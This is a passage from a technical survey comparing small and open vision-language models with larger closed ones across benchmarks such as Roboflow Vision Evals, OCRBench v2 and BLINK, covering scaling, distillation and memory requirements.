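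A second kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they look because the labels already depend on how similar the two answers are, and similar answers tend to produce similar activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an absent image and answer from that. They cite VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. Giving the Ovis model the question lowered the average log-probability of the correct answer on VQA-RAD but raised it on MMMU-Pro, so clues in the text seem less able to explain the mirages on VQA-RAD. If the second mechanism is real, removing guessable questions from a benchmark won't eliminate it.

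The evidence for two mechanisms is still thin. The Ovis probes were trained on only 164 paired examples, 18 of them from MedXpertQA. The labels are also uncertain, because a model could guess correctly without an image and then reach the same answer by examining the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the activations the probes identify and checking whether the model's answers change.

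## Small and open models on broad tests of vision

Developers have tuned small models heavily for document pages, screen buttons and medical images. Tests that mix several kinds of visual task are a better guide to what such models can do elsewhere. These tests show two gaps that people often confuse, one between open and closed models and one between small and large models. The size of both depends on the test. In November 2026, the best open-weight model on one broad test trailed the best closed model by about 20 percentage points. On a March 2026 test of reading text in images, the gap between open and closed models was about two points.

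### Roboflow's Vision Evals

Roboflow, which sells tools for building computer-vision systems, ranks 68 models on five tasks in its *Vision Evals*. The company last updated the scores on 10 November 2026.

- **Object detection:** The model draws a box around each object and labels it. A box counts as correct if the label is right and its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. If the true box is 100 pixels square, a box of the same size that is 30 pixels too far to the right passes (0.54), but one that is 40 pixels off fails (0.43). The score, mean average precision, combines how many boxes are correct with how many objects the model finds.
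- **Counting:** The model gives the exact number of a specified thing.
- **Identification:** The model names a specific entity in the image.
- **OCR:** The model reads text. A program checks single values for an exact match, transcripts for similarity, and structured data field by field. For text that the model must also locate, it checks the words and the box.
- **Reasoning:** The model answers questions that take more than reading or spotting something.

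Another model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, grades the answers on counting, identification and reasoning against the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 89.4%. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, has 69.5%, but its average covers only four tasks because it has no OCR score yet.

| Task | Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | Qwen3.8 27B (open) | Kimi K2.6 (open, 1 trillion) |
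|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 84.5 | 65.7 | 35.7 |
| Counting | 90.1 | 64.9 | 56.8 |
| Identification | 93.8 | 85.4 | 78.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.4 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Average of these four | 90.0 | 69.5 | 52.4 |
| OCR | 87.2 | No score | 54.4 |

On the same four tasks, the gap between the best closed and the best open model is 20.5 points. The gap does not simply reflect size, because Qwen3.8 27B beats Kimi K2.6, an open model with nearly 40 times as many parameters, by 17 points. Kimi K2.6 dates from April 2026, so its age may partly explain its lower score.

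Qwen3.8 27B is the best open-weight model in the ranking, so any open model there with fewer than ten billion parameters scores lower and trails Gemini 4 Carbon by more than 20 points. The sixteen models without OCR scores, which Roboflow runs on its own computers, have averages from 28.3% to 69.5%. Some of the low averages probably have more to do with answer formats than with visual ability. One of the sixteen scores 71.9% on identification but 0.0% on object detection, probably because it writes its box coordinates in a form that the scoring program can't use. Without the detection task, its average would be 44.5% instead of 33.4%.

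### The judge, the effort setting and the company's interests

Gemini 4 Carbon comes first, and a Gemini model grades three of the five tasks, but the choice of judge can't account for most of the gap. The other two tasks, OCR and object detection, have no AI judge, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on OCR and second on detection, where it leads Qwen by 19 points. On the three graded tasks, the judge might be more lenient towards answers phrased like its own, but it only checks whether an answer agrees with a known correct one, which leaves little room for bias.

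The effort setting is a more serious concern. Roboflow tests models at low and high reasoning effort, and its overall ranking uses the low setting. For Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, low effort switches reasoning off. For Gemini, Claude and GPT models, it sets their reasoning controls to a low level, which may still let them reason a little before answering. This would favour the closed models, and the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen is widest on the reasoning task, at 29 points. The effort setting is less likely to explain the gap on detection.

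Roboflow's business probably affects the choice of tasks more than the order of the models. Detection and counting, which are typical jobs for the systems its customers build, make up two fifths of the score. Results showing that general-purpose models miss objects could also help Roboflow sell tools for training specialised detectors. Neither interest gives it an obvious reason to prefer Google to Alibaba. But for a company that mainly needs to read receipts or answer questions about photographs, the scores for those tasks are more useful than the average.

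### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between open and closed models by how much earlier closed models reached the same score. Its general measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number and is not specifically a test of vision. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). An estimate from October 2025 was about three months.

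Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. However, the scores are uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of closed models released more than six months apart. The average delay over several models is therefore more reliable than the delay for any one of them.

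The delay was longer on a visual test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a benchmark of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, based on 60 photographs of three pieces being built. By September 2026 scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If progress were steady, that delay would mean a gap of roughly 36 percentage points between models available at the same time. The test covers only three pieces of furniture, so the seven-month delay may not hold for other visual tasks.

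Roboflow's results are consistent with a longer delay for open models in vision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scores above 71% on the four tasks for which Qwen3.8 27B has results. In November 2026, the best open model in that ranking had still not caught up with Gemini, a closed model that was almost nine months old.

These delays concern the best open models, most of which are far too large for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Its later work on open models, up to October 2026, doesn't update that estimate. A consumer card can hold models well above ten billion parameters, so the delay for small models as defined here is probably longer.

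### Reading text in images: OCRBench v2

Open and compact models come much closer on OCRBench v2, a test of text in images. Its English part averages scores on eight skills, and its Chinese part averages five. The English skills include recognising text, extracting named fields, doing calculations and *spotting*, which means reading text and giving its position. The table shows results from the March 2026 ranking, with an extra column that leaves out spotting.

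| Model | Weights | Language model | English | English without spotting | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDL Frontier | Closed | Not published | 68.1 | 68.2 | 61.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Open | 30 billion | 65.8 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Not published | 63.4 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Open | 9 billion | 59.0 | 65.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 9 billion | 58.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
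| GPT-5.2 | Closed | Not published | 50.5 | 57.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Not published | 48.4 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | Open | 8 billion | 44.7 | 51.1 | 21.1 |

In English, the best open model scores 2.3 points below the best closed one. The best open model with about nine billion parameters scores another 6.8 points lower, so size matters more than openness on this test. In Chinese, Qwen3.5-9B ranks second of 22 models, level with Gemini 3 Pro.

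Spotting distorts the English averages because many models score close to zero on it. GPT-5.2 gets 2.2, although it scores 57.5 for recognising text. The benchmark's developers found that spotting scores depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.1 with the standard prompt in their September 2025 ranking, but 51.6 on the public questions when they asked for positions in the format it had learned. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model leads GPT-5 by 56.4 to 55.5 on the English average, but GPT-5 leads by 62.6 to 54.7 when spotting is excluded.

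The small models generally still do well when spotting is left out. GLM-4.6V-Flash moves ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen3.5-9B stays ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But some of the closed models' scores look too low. Gemini 3 Pro gets 49.7 for calculation, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.6. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in settings or in how the newer model words its answers than from much worse arithmetic. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's calculation score, Gemini 3 Pro would average 67.8, almost level with the leader. The ranking also predates the Gemini 4 models that lead Roboflow's OCR task.

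### Small objects in large photographs

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found a near-tie in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* They generated 18,204 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the kinds, number and positions of small objects in 3,034 driving, aerial and underwater images. Each object covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. Across all three settings, GPT-5.2 answered 59.0% correctly, InternVL3.5-14B 58.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 57.6%.

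The comparison is weak evidence of how the best closed models perform. Han and colleagues tested three, and ran two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning. The third, GPT-5.2, was the strongest, but the pointing tests for Molmo2 suggest that OpenAI's models of that period had trouble with coordinates.

The most surprising result was on driving scenes, where two models with 3 billion parameters came first, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and VLM-R1, which is built on it. Their lead comes from one of the six kinds of question, in which the model must choose the correct box coordinates for an object inside a marked area.

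| Model | Parameters | Driving, all questions | Driving, location only | Driving, without location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 3 billion | 65.6 | 89.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 billion | 65.4 | 87.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not published | 61.2 | 46.1 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 14 billion | 59.5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 54.3 | 24.9 | 60.2 |

InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B did no better on location questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL was trained to give positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the image size. If the answer options are in pixels, as their source annotations appear to be, a Qwen3-VL model would have to convert them first. Results for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fit this explanation. It answered 63.9% of location questions correctly on aerial images 800 pixels wide, where the two scales nearly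 agree, but only 23.5% on a set of much larger ones. However, objects also take up less of a large image, which would make those questions harder anyway.

Without the location questions, the order changes and GPT-5.2 leads both 3-billion-parameter models by more than three points. Size still helps only a little. Within the InternVL3.5 family, increasing the parameters from 1 to 14 billion raised scores by 4 to 7 points, depending on the setting. On driving scenes, the 4-billion version did worse than the smallest.

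Specialised training also produced smaller gains here than on document pages. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 11,226 similar questions, its averages rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so fuller training might produce larger gains.

People scored 82.5%, more than 20 points above all the models. The human score is rough, since the human percentages correspond to about 21 questions of each kind for driving and perhaps only seven for underwater scenes. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the models' scores are close together partly because they all do badly.

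### A claim for 850 million parameters

In December 2026 Tether AI Research, part of the cryptocurrency company Tether, released VisionPsy2-850M, a general-purpose model meant to run on phones. According to Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026), Tether reports that the model averages 69.30 over 26 benchmarks, the highest of the models under 4 billion parameters that Tether evaluated. Qwen3.5-2B, which has more than twice as many parameters, averages 69.25.

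AiSeek's *VisionPsy2‑850M tops sub‑4 B VLMs with a 69.30 benchmark average* (2026) compares only small open models, so its claim concerns only size. The largest model it reports VisionPsy2 beating is Gemma 4 E4B, at "5.3×" VisionPsy2's size. That ratio uses Gemma's effective parameters instead of its larger total.

VisionPsy2-850M keeps the architecture of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Tether trained it partly by distillation from Qwen3.5-2B, which it now matches on standard tests. This is a good result for phone users, but it is less surprising than a small model matching a larger one without distillation from it.

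| Category | Benchmarks | VisionPsy2-850M | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text in images | 8 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 70.1 |
| Visual perception | 8 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 57.8 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 8 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 51.0 |
| Instructions and reliability | 2 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.7 |
| Published average | 26 | 69.30 | 69.25 | 59.70 |

VisionPsy2's gain of almost ten points over Qwen3.5-0.8B is substantial, but its lead of 0.05 points over Qwen3.5-2B depends on a single benchmark. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a limit on length, VisionPsy2 scores 58.35 and Qwen3.5-2B scores 52.10. Without that benchmark, Qwen3.5-2B would lead by about 0.2 points. The published figures are also too imprecise to settle the order. Recalculating the averages from the category scores gives 69.9 for VisionPsy2 and 69.4 for Qwen3.5-2B, which shifts VisionPsy2's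 average by 0.6 points, twelve times its published lead.

An average can hide real differences too. VisionPsy2-490M, a smaller version, averages 60.98, ahead of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but scores two points lower on documents, so someone who wants to read forms on a phone would do better with Qwen3.5-0.8B. Easy benchmarks also shrink the differences between models. On DocVQA, which tests models with questions about documents, VisionPsy2-850M scores 95.55, so no larger model could lead it by more than 4.45 points, even if it were much better at reading harder pages.

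The choice of benchmarks also changes the averages. In Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which introduced the previous generation in July, Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 66.1 over 17 benchmarks, compared with 59.70 over the 26 used in December. The July post also shows that a model can win on individual benchmarks despite a lower average. VisionPsy-Nano, with 460 million parameters, averaged 62.3, but Tether highlighted three full benchmarks and three subsets on which it beat Qwen3.5-0.8B and two other models of about that size. On one subset of 40 questions, it led the next-best model by 57.5% to 55.0%, a difference of one question. Tether acknowledges that the larger models win on average.

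Qwen3.6-27B marked the free-form answers for both generations. It had also been the earlier model's teacher, so it might have favoured answers that resembled its own. To check for this, Tether AI Research had two OpenAI models mark the answers instead. VisionPsy-Nano's lead over its closest rival of the same size stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 points, which suggests that the choice of judge made little difference to that comparison.

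OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6* describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model that matches Qwen3.5-2B "on many benchmarks". In independent testing reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB launches MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B Instruct* (2026), the model scored 13 points on a general intelligence index, compared with 10 for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 15 for Qwen3.5-2B, all without reasoning. It scored 38% on the college-level questions of MMMU-Pro, the best result for an open-weight model under two billion parameters, compared with 26% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

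That result is still far below those of frontier models. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored higher without the images than MiniCPM-V 4.6 did with them. The test settings differ, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. Artificial Analysis also found that MiniCPM-V 4.6 recalls facts poorly, as other models under two billion parameters do.

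## Why some visual tasks need less model than others

Models of about one billion parameters lead on OmniDocBench, yet models of that size trail the largest ones by more than 40 points on college-level questions about images. Four explanations could account for the difference:

- The answer is in the image, so the model needs little outside knowledge.
- A program can produce or check correct answers, which makes training data and rewards cheap.
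- The inputs are all of one kind.
- The large rivals never trained for the format that the test requires.

On document pages all four apply to some extent, so that case alone can't separate them. Other tasks can:

| Task | Answer is in the image | Correct training answers are cheap | Inputs are narrow | Rivals lack the format | Small models against the best large ones tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
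| Transcribing OmniDocBench pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ahead |
| Transcribing photographs of unfamiliar pages | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly behind |
| Finding buttons on a screen | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Older rivals only | About six points behind |
| Pointing in video | Yes | No | No | Yes | Well ahead |
| Counting in video | Yes | No | No | No | Level |
| Common findings on chest X-rays | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
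| College and medical exam questions | No | No | No | No | Far behind |

### Testing the four explanations

Pointing and counting in video are the most useful tasks to compare, because both require a model to find the objects. Molmo2-8B scored almost twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro at pointing, but the two were level at counting, where the answer is a number. The unfamiliar answer format therefore probably explains much of the lead in pointing. Cheap training data can't explain that lead, because people clicked the training points by hand.

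A large model can also lose because the service shrinks or rejects the image before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how commercial services handle large images. Recent Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on the long side, so a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide shrinks by a third, and a 32-pixel icon becomes about 21 pixels wide. OpenAI's default setting rejects a photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels. On 601 questions about small details in large photos, Vohra and Xu sent each photo as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles. Accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. For GPT-6.1 Sol it rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because the service no longer rejected the photos. These gains exceed many of the leads that developers report for small models. Document parsers that crop each region already have a similar advantage.

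The bottom row of the table differs from the rest in how much outside knowledge it requires. MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion parameters, matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro on several image tests but scored only 26.4% on a medical exam, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%. Tasks can still be hard when the answer is fully visible. Models of every size count badly in crowded videos, and they all trail people by more than 20 points on small objects in large photos.

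Zhao and colleagues sorted their benchmark questions into six skills and six kinds of scene, then estimated the error that would remain however large the model and however many image tokens it received. This remaining error was close to zero for reading text and identifying objects in most kinds of scene, but 78% for reasoning about aerial images. The skill accounted for about 37% of the variation in these estimates and the kind of scene for 8%. A low remaining error doesn't prove that a small model is enough, because removing the errors may still take a larger model or higher resolution. On about 31% of the questions, accuracy averaged below 20% across all the model sizes and resolutions tested. Small and large models tie on such questions because both fail, which may explain some of the near-ties on hard benchmarks.

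Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation either, because small models do badly on multiple-choice exams, which a program can mark as easily as a click. The supply of correct examples distinguishes pages and screens. A developer can write a page in code, render it, and know every word and position on it, but nobody can render a real X-ray from its diagnosis. The contribution of automatic rewards varies. Reinforcement learning accounted for 0.45 of MinerU2.5-Pro's 2.71-point gain. With the in-or-out click reward, it accounted for 6.4 of the 7.3 points that BiGrounder-4B gained from its two training stages.

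Training on a narrow range of inputs helps a small model but limits what it can handle afterwards. On photographed pages, performance dropped more for layout-first parsers than for general-purpose models, and the medical model tuned mostly on SLAKE got worse at VQA-RAD's open questions. Developers can widen the range by adding training data, as Baidu did when it trained later versions of PaddleOCR-VL to handle photographs, but they have to anticipate each new kind of input.

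### Shrinking only the language model

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. Endo and Yeung-Levy ran a more controlled test, building four VLMs with the same type of vision encoder and connector but with Qwen3 language models of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. After training the connector on captions, they trained all the parameters on 574,000 single-image examples and then on a mixture of 309,000 multi-image and 150,000 single-image examples. The training data covered every task in the test, so all four models had been trained on the same tasks.

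Performance on most tasks fell only a little when the language model shrank from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters, and the large drops were on tasks that depend mainly on vision. Performance fell by 48% on grounding, which means locating a described object, and by 38% on NIGHTS, a test of how similar images look. It fell much less on ScienceQA, which tests knowledge. This is surprising because a VLM stores most of its knowledge in the language model, and the vision encoder hadn't shrunk.

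Endo and Yeung-Levy then compared each task's drop in score from shrinking the model with how much the 8-billion-parameter version's score depended on the image, which they measured by testing it with and without the image. For most tasks, the more the score depended on the image, the more it fell when the model was smaller. Guessable questions may explain part of this pattern. A small model trained on ScienceQA's practice questions can learn from the text alone which answers tend to be right, which would hide a loss of knowledge.

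ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, was the exception. The model scored close to zero without the image, but even the smallest version did very well when given the image. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest this is because the task requires only simple perception and made up a large share of the training data.

### Separating perception from reasoning

A model may answer a visual question poorly because it missed a detail or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. To separate these causes, Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two models. A VLM described the parts of the image relevant to the question, and a language model answered from that description without seeing the image. They could then shrink either model while keeping the other at full size.

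Shrinking the language model inside the describing VLM from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on tasks from the training data and 7 points on MMStar, a separate benchmark. Shrinking the answering model caused losses of about the same size. A smaller describing model lowered accuracy even on questions meant to test logic, but made little difference on mathematics. It also lowered MMStar accuracy in two released model families, by 5.3 points in Gemma 3 and 4.3 in InternVL2.5.

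In this experiment, "perception" includes writing the description. The models had trained largely on questions with short answers, so a small model might encode a detail but leave it out of the description. After training on 950,000 image captions, shrinking the model reduced performance less, which suggests that part of the original drop came from weaker descriptive skill.

Endo and Yeung-Levy's remedy, *visual extraction tuning*, teaches this skill directly. They had Qwen3-VL-8B turn 382,000 training questions into descriptions that emphasise the details needed for each answer, then trained the small describers on those descriptions. The table shows accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter answering model.

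| Describer's language model | Training | Tasks from the training data | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Captions | 77.6 | 40.4 |
| 0.6 billion | Captions and extraction | 82.8 | 44.0 |
| 1.7 billion | Captions and extraction | 84.4 | 49.0 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter version had scored 80.3 and 44.4 with captions alone. Extraction training therefore helped both sizes, but the gap between them on MMStar grew from 4.0 to 5.0 points, so model size still mattered.

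The final two-part system also lets its small answering model reason step by step. With language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it scores 80.3 on the familiar tasks and 46.6 on MMStar, slightly ahead of an earlier two-part system with models of 7 and 70 billion. A single InternVL2.5 model with a half-billion-parameter language model scores higher, at 83.2 and 48.2, but it trained on 64 million visual examples, compared with 2.4 million for the final system. More training therefore helped a tiny model at least as much as the new method did.

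The two-part design is also slower, and the answering model can't recover from a bad description. In one example, the describer called a green softball "bright yellow", so the answering model chose yellow.

### Why small specialists escape the loss

Differences in training explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the success of small models at reading pages and finding buttons, which both depend heavily on vision. Endo and Yeung-Levy's models were trained on about a million examples spread across many tasks, while MinerU2.5-Pro was trained on 65.5 million, nearly all for document parsing.

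Endo and Yeung-Levy similarly hypothesise that a model learns skills in separate chunks, that a smaller model can learn fewer of them, and that general visual training requires many. A specialist needs only a few and can devote all its capacity to them. The ImageNet exception fits this account, and so does the success of extraction tuning, which replaces many ways of using an image with one. They didn't train the 0.6-billion-parameter version on grounding alone, which would be the most direct test.

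The models compared also differ in size. The 48% and 38% figures are for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, whereas the best small models for screen tasks have 4 to 9 billion in total. Document parsers are harder to explain because their language models are very small. MinerU2.5-Pro pairs a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with a 675-million-parameter vision encoder, so more than half of its parameters are for vision.

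*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a test in which language models answered visual questions from text instead of pixels. With a fully correct description of the image, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 61.5% of questions correctly, compared with 86.6% at 1.5 billion and 97.0% at 7 billion. The smallest model often failed even when it didn't have to perceive anything. When the text came from an imperfect perception system, the scores fell to 51.4%, 73.6% and 78.9%. Imperfect perception therefore accounted for just under half of the errors at 1.5 billion parameters and most of them at 7 billion.

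A half-billion-parameter language model can evidently copy a complicated table but fail to answer varied questions about an image. A document parser gets the same few instructions on every page, so it never has to infer what the user wants to know. This may be the main reason specialised models can be smaller.

### Missing training or missing capacity

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, show how far training and components can move a score without a larger language model. They tested whether models could tell apart similar flowers, pets, foods and everyday objects. Each question had five options, and the four wrong ones were those that a separate vision model found most similar to the image. Starting from a weak design, they changed one component at a time while keeping the language model at about 7 billion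 parameters:

| Version | Fine-grained recognition | General visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Connector pretrained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Newer language model, Qwen2 | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Stronger vision encoder | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Language model also trained during pretraining | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL's base model, with the same final fine-tuning | 85.5 | 61.1 |
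| Qwen2-VL-7B as released | 87.9 | 62.4 |

Each of the four changes added about five points to recognition. On general questions, the newer language model accounted for 7.1 of the 10.6 points gained, and the stronger encoder for only 1.2. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks could therefore miss most of a better encoder's benefit.

The largest gap, 12.1 points, is between Ghosh and colleagues' best version and Qwen2-VL's base model with the same fine-tuning. They attribute it mainly to pretraining data, since Alibaba pretrained Qwen2-VL on 1.4 trillion tokens and their own pretraining sets had roughly 200 to 400 million. The architectures also differ, so this explanation is an inference from the scale of the data.

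The first Molmo's vision encoder captured differences between similar objects that the full model didn't use well. The full model scored 68.4% on these tests, while the encoder scored 86.7% when the researchers used it alone to match images with names. Missing training can thus reduce accuracy far more than many differences in size do, although Ghosh and colleagues didn't test what a larger language model would have added.

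Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, varied the size of the language model instead. They connected one vision encoder to text-only language models of 4 to 743 billion parameters and trained only the connector, which had about 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro's college-level questions, scores rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, and to about 57% for two models with more than 500 billion. The largest model scored 42.3% without the images, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter model scored with them, although the largest model was allowed to reason at much greater length. On questions like these, much of what a large language model contributes is unrelated to vision.

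Scores on six single-image perception tasks from the BLINK benchmark rose much less, from 44.4% at 4 billion parameters to 52.6% at 32 billion and 50.9% at 743 billion. Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of perception stops improving early. But guessing would score 41.9%, so the scores may have levelled off because the connector had learned too little, regardless of the language model's size.

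Their next experiment supports that reading. They trained the connector further on just 1,000 examples of a single task:

| BLINK task | 32 billion, before and after | 743 billion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in two photos | 26.2 → 53.5 | 26.2 → 56.4 |
| Judging which images are similar | 59.3 → 79.3 | 57.8 → 84.4 |
| Locating an object | 45.9 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 63.1 |
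| Matching corresponding parts of different objects | 26.6 → 28.1 | 23.7 → 40.3 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 19.2 → 16.9 | 23.8 → 33.8 |

On the first three tasks, a thousand examples helped far more than a 23-fold increase in size. On the last two, which require knowing what the parts are or do, the larger model gained at least 10 points, while the smaller one hardly changed. The results are rough, because Lee and colleagues trained each version once and most BLINK tasks have fewer than 150 questions. Even the smaller of these two models has well over ten billion parameters.

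*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open models from four families and looked for types of question on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. It found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, most often in the BLINK benchmark. On BLINK's jigsaw questions, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84.0%, while the 30-billion-parameter version, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, scored 60.0%. Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance, because Saxena and colleagues used the same data to select the cases and to measure them.

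The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons. In comparisons between the smallest and largest models of the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller one clearly led in only 9 of 666. Differences in training can therefore outweigh a modest difference in size, but they rarely outweigh a very large one when neither model is a specialist.

The studies suggest that small models fall short on recognition, localisation and transcription mostly because they lack the relevant training, at least down to about a billion parameters. Capacity matters more when a task requires broad knowledge or answers to varied questions. The experiments that vary both training and size below ten billion parameters cover only a few sizes and training methods, so exactly how much each factor contributes remains unknown.

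### How larger models supply the training

Small models get much of their training from larger ones. A larger model can write the training answers, provide token probabilities for the small model to match, as with OvisOCR2, or filter and correct answers from elsewhere. How well the small model can perform depends partly on whether anyone can check those answers.

Wang and colleagues drew labels for MinerU2.5-Pro from models that all score lower than the finished parser. The best of them, PaddleOCR-VL, scores 1.6 points below it on OmniDocBench v1.6.

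Keeping only the labels on which two models agree can give a third model much better training examples than either labeller could provide alone. Suppose each labeller misreads 10% of tables and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the tables and both are wrong on 1%, so at most one in 82 of the labels they agree on is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that different parsers tend to fail on the same hard pages. Asking a model to check its own transcript didn't solve this, because models usually approved what they had written. So the team had a model compare rendered transcripts with the original pages, because a missing mark in table code is hard to spot as text but can visibly break the rendered table.

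The second example is a task that depends on knowledge. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models*, asked models to identify a bird, dog, flower, dish, vegetable or aircraft and then answer a question about it, such as when the aircraft first flew. GPT-4o wrote training answers from Wikipedia articles, and the team trained InternVL2.5-8B on these answers and other examples from the same six image collections.

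| Subject | InternVL2.5-8B before | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 27.7 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Dogs | 24.9 | 57.2 | 62.8 |
| Flowers | 31.0 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| Food | 42.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| Vegetables and fruit | 21.5 | 55.3 | 60.2 |
| Aircraft | 16.8 | 31.8 | 63.8 |

The small model gained 15 to 34 points but stayed below GPT-4o on every subject. The comparison may favour GPT-4o, because it wrote the test questions and reference answers, and its smaller version graded the results. But Pang and colleagues report that the grades closely matched those of people and of a Claude model, so grading bias is unlikely to explain a 32-point gap on aircraft. Bad labels are also an unlikely cause, because the image collections supplied the correct names. The small model's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten passes through the recognition examples, which suggests that it learns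 this kind of knowledge slowly.

A small model can outperform its teachers on a narrow task when developers filter or check the labels, but its further progress may still depend on those teachers. Comparing labellers' answers doesn't expose errors on pages that all of them misread in the same way, and a good parser has the most to learn from these pages. Wang and colleagues used human experts for such pages, but the experts started from Gemini 3 Pro's drafts. Without a strong model to write drafts, a team would need more human work, which Molmo2's developers accepted when they collected their video data.

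Small specialist models can replace larger ones as teachers for part of a new model's training. Eight of them helped teach Xiaomi-OCR-0, with corrections from a much larger model. This makes developers less dependent on the largest models, but the new model can learn mistakes that the specialists share.

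## Cost, hardware, privacy and licences

A small open model can be a better choice than a larger one even if it performs the same or slightly worse, because its users control it and can choose where it runs. A hospital can run it on its own computers, an app developer can put it on a phone, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model. A company with millions of pages to transcribe may also pay less, although some small closed models are now so cheap that it would save little.

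### Memory

The memory needed for a model's parameters follows from their number and the bits used to store each one:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each. *Quantisation* rounds them to fewer bits, often 4, which saves memory but can lower accuracy.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
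|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 1.8 GB | 0.45 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

4-bit model files take up more than 4 bits per parameter, because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parameters at higher precision. localmodel-run, a site that estimates hardware needs, lists a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 5.62 GB, or about 5.4 bits for each of the model's 8.29 billion parameters in total. The site estimates that running the model takes about 7.1 GB of memory.

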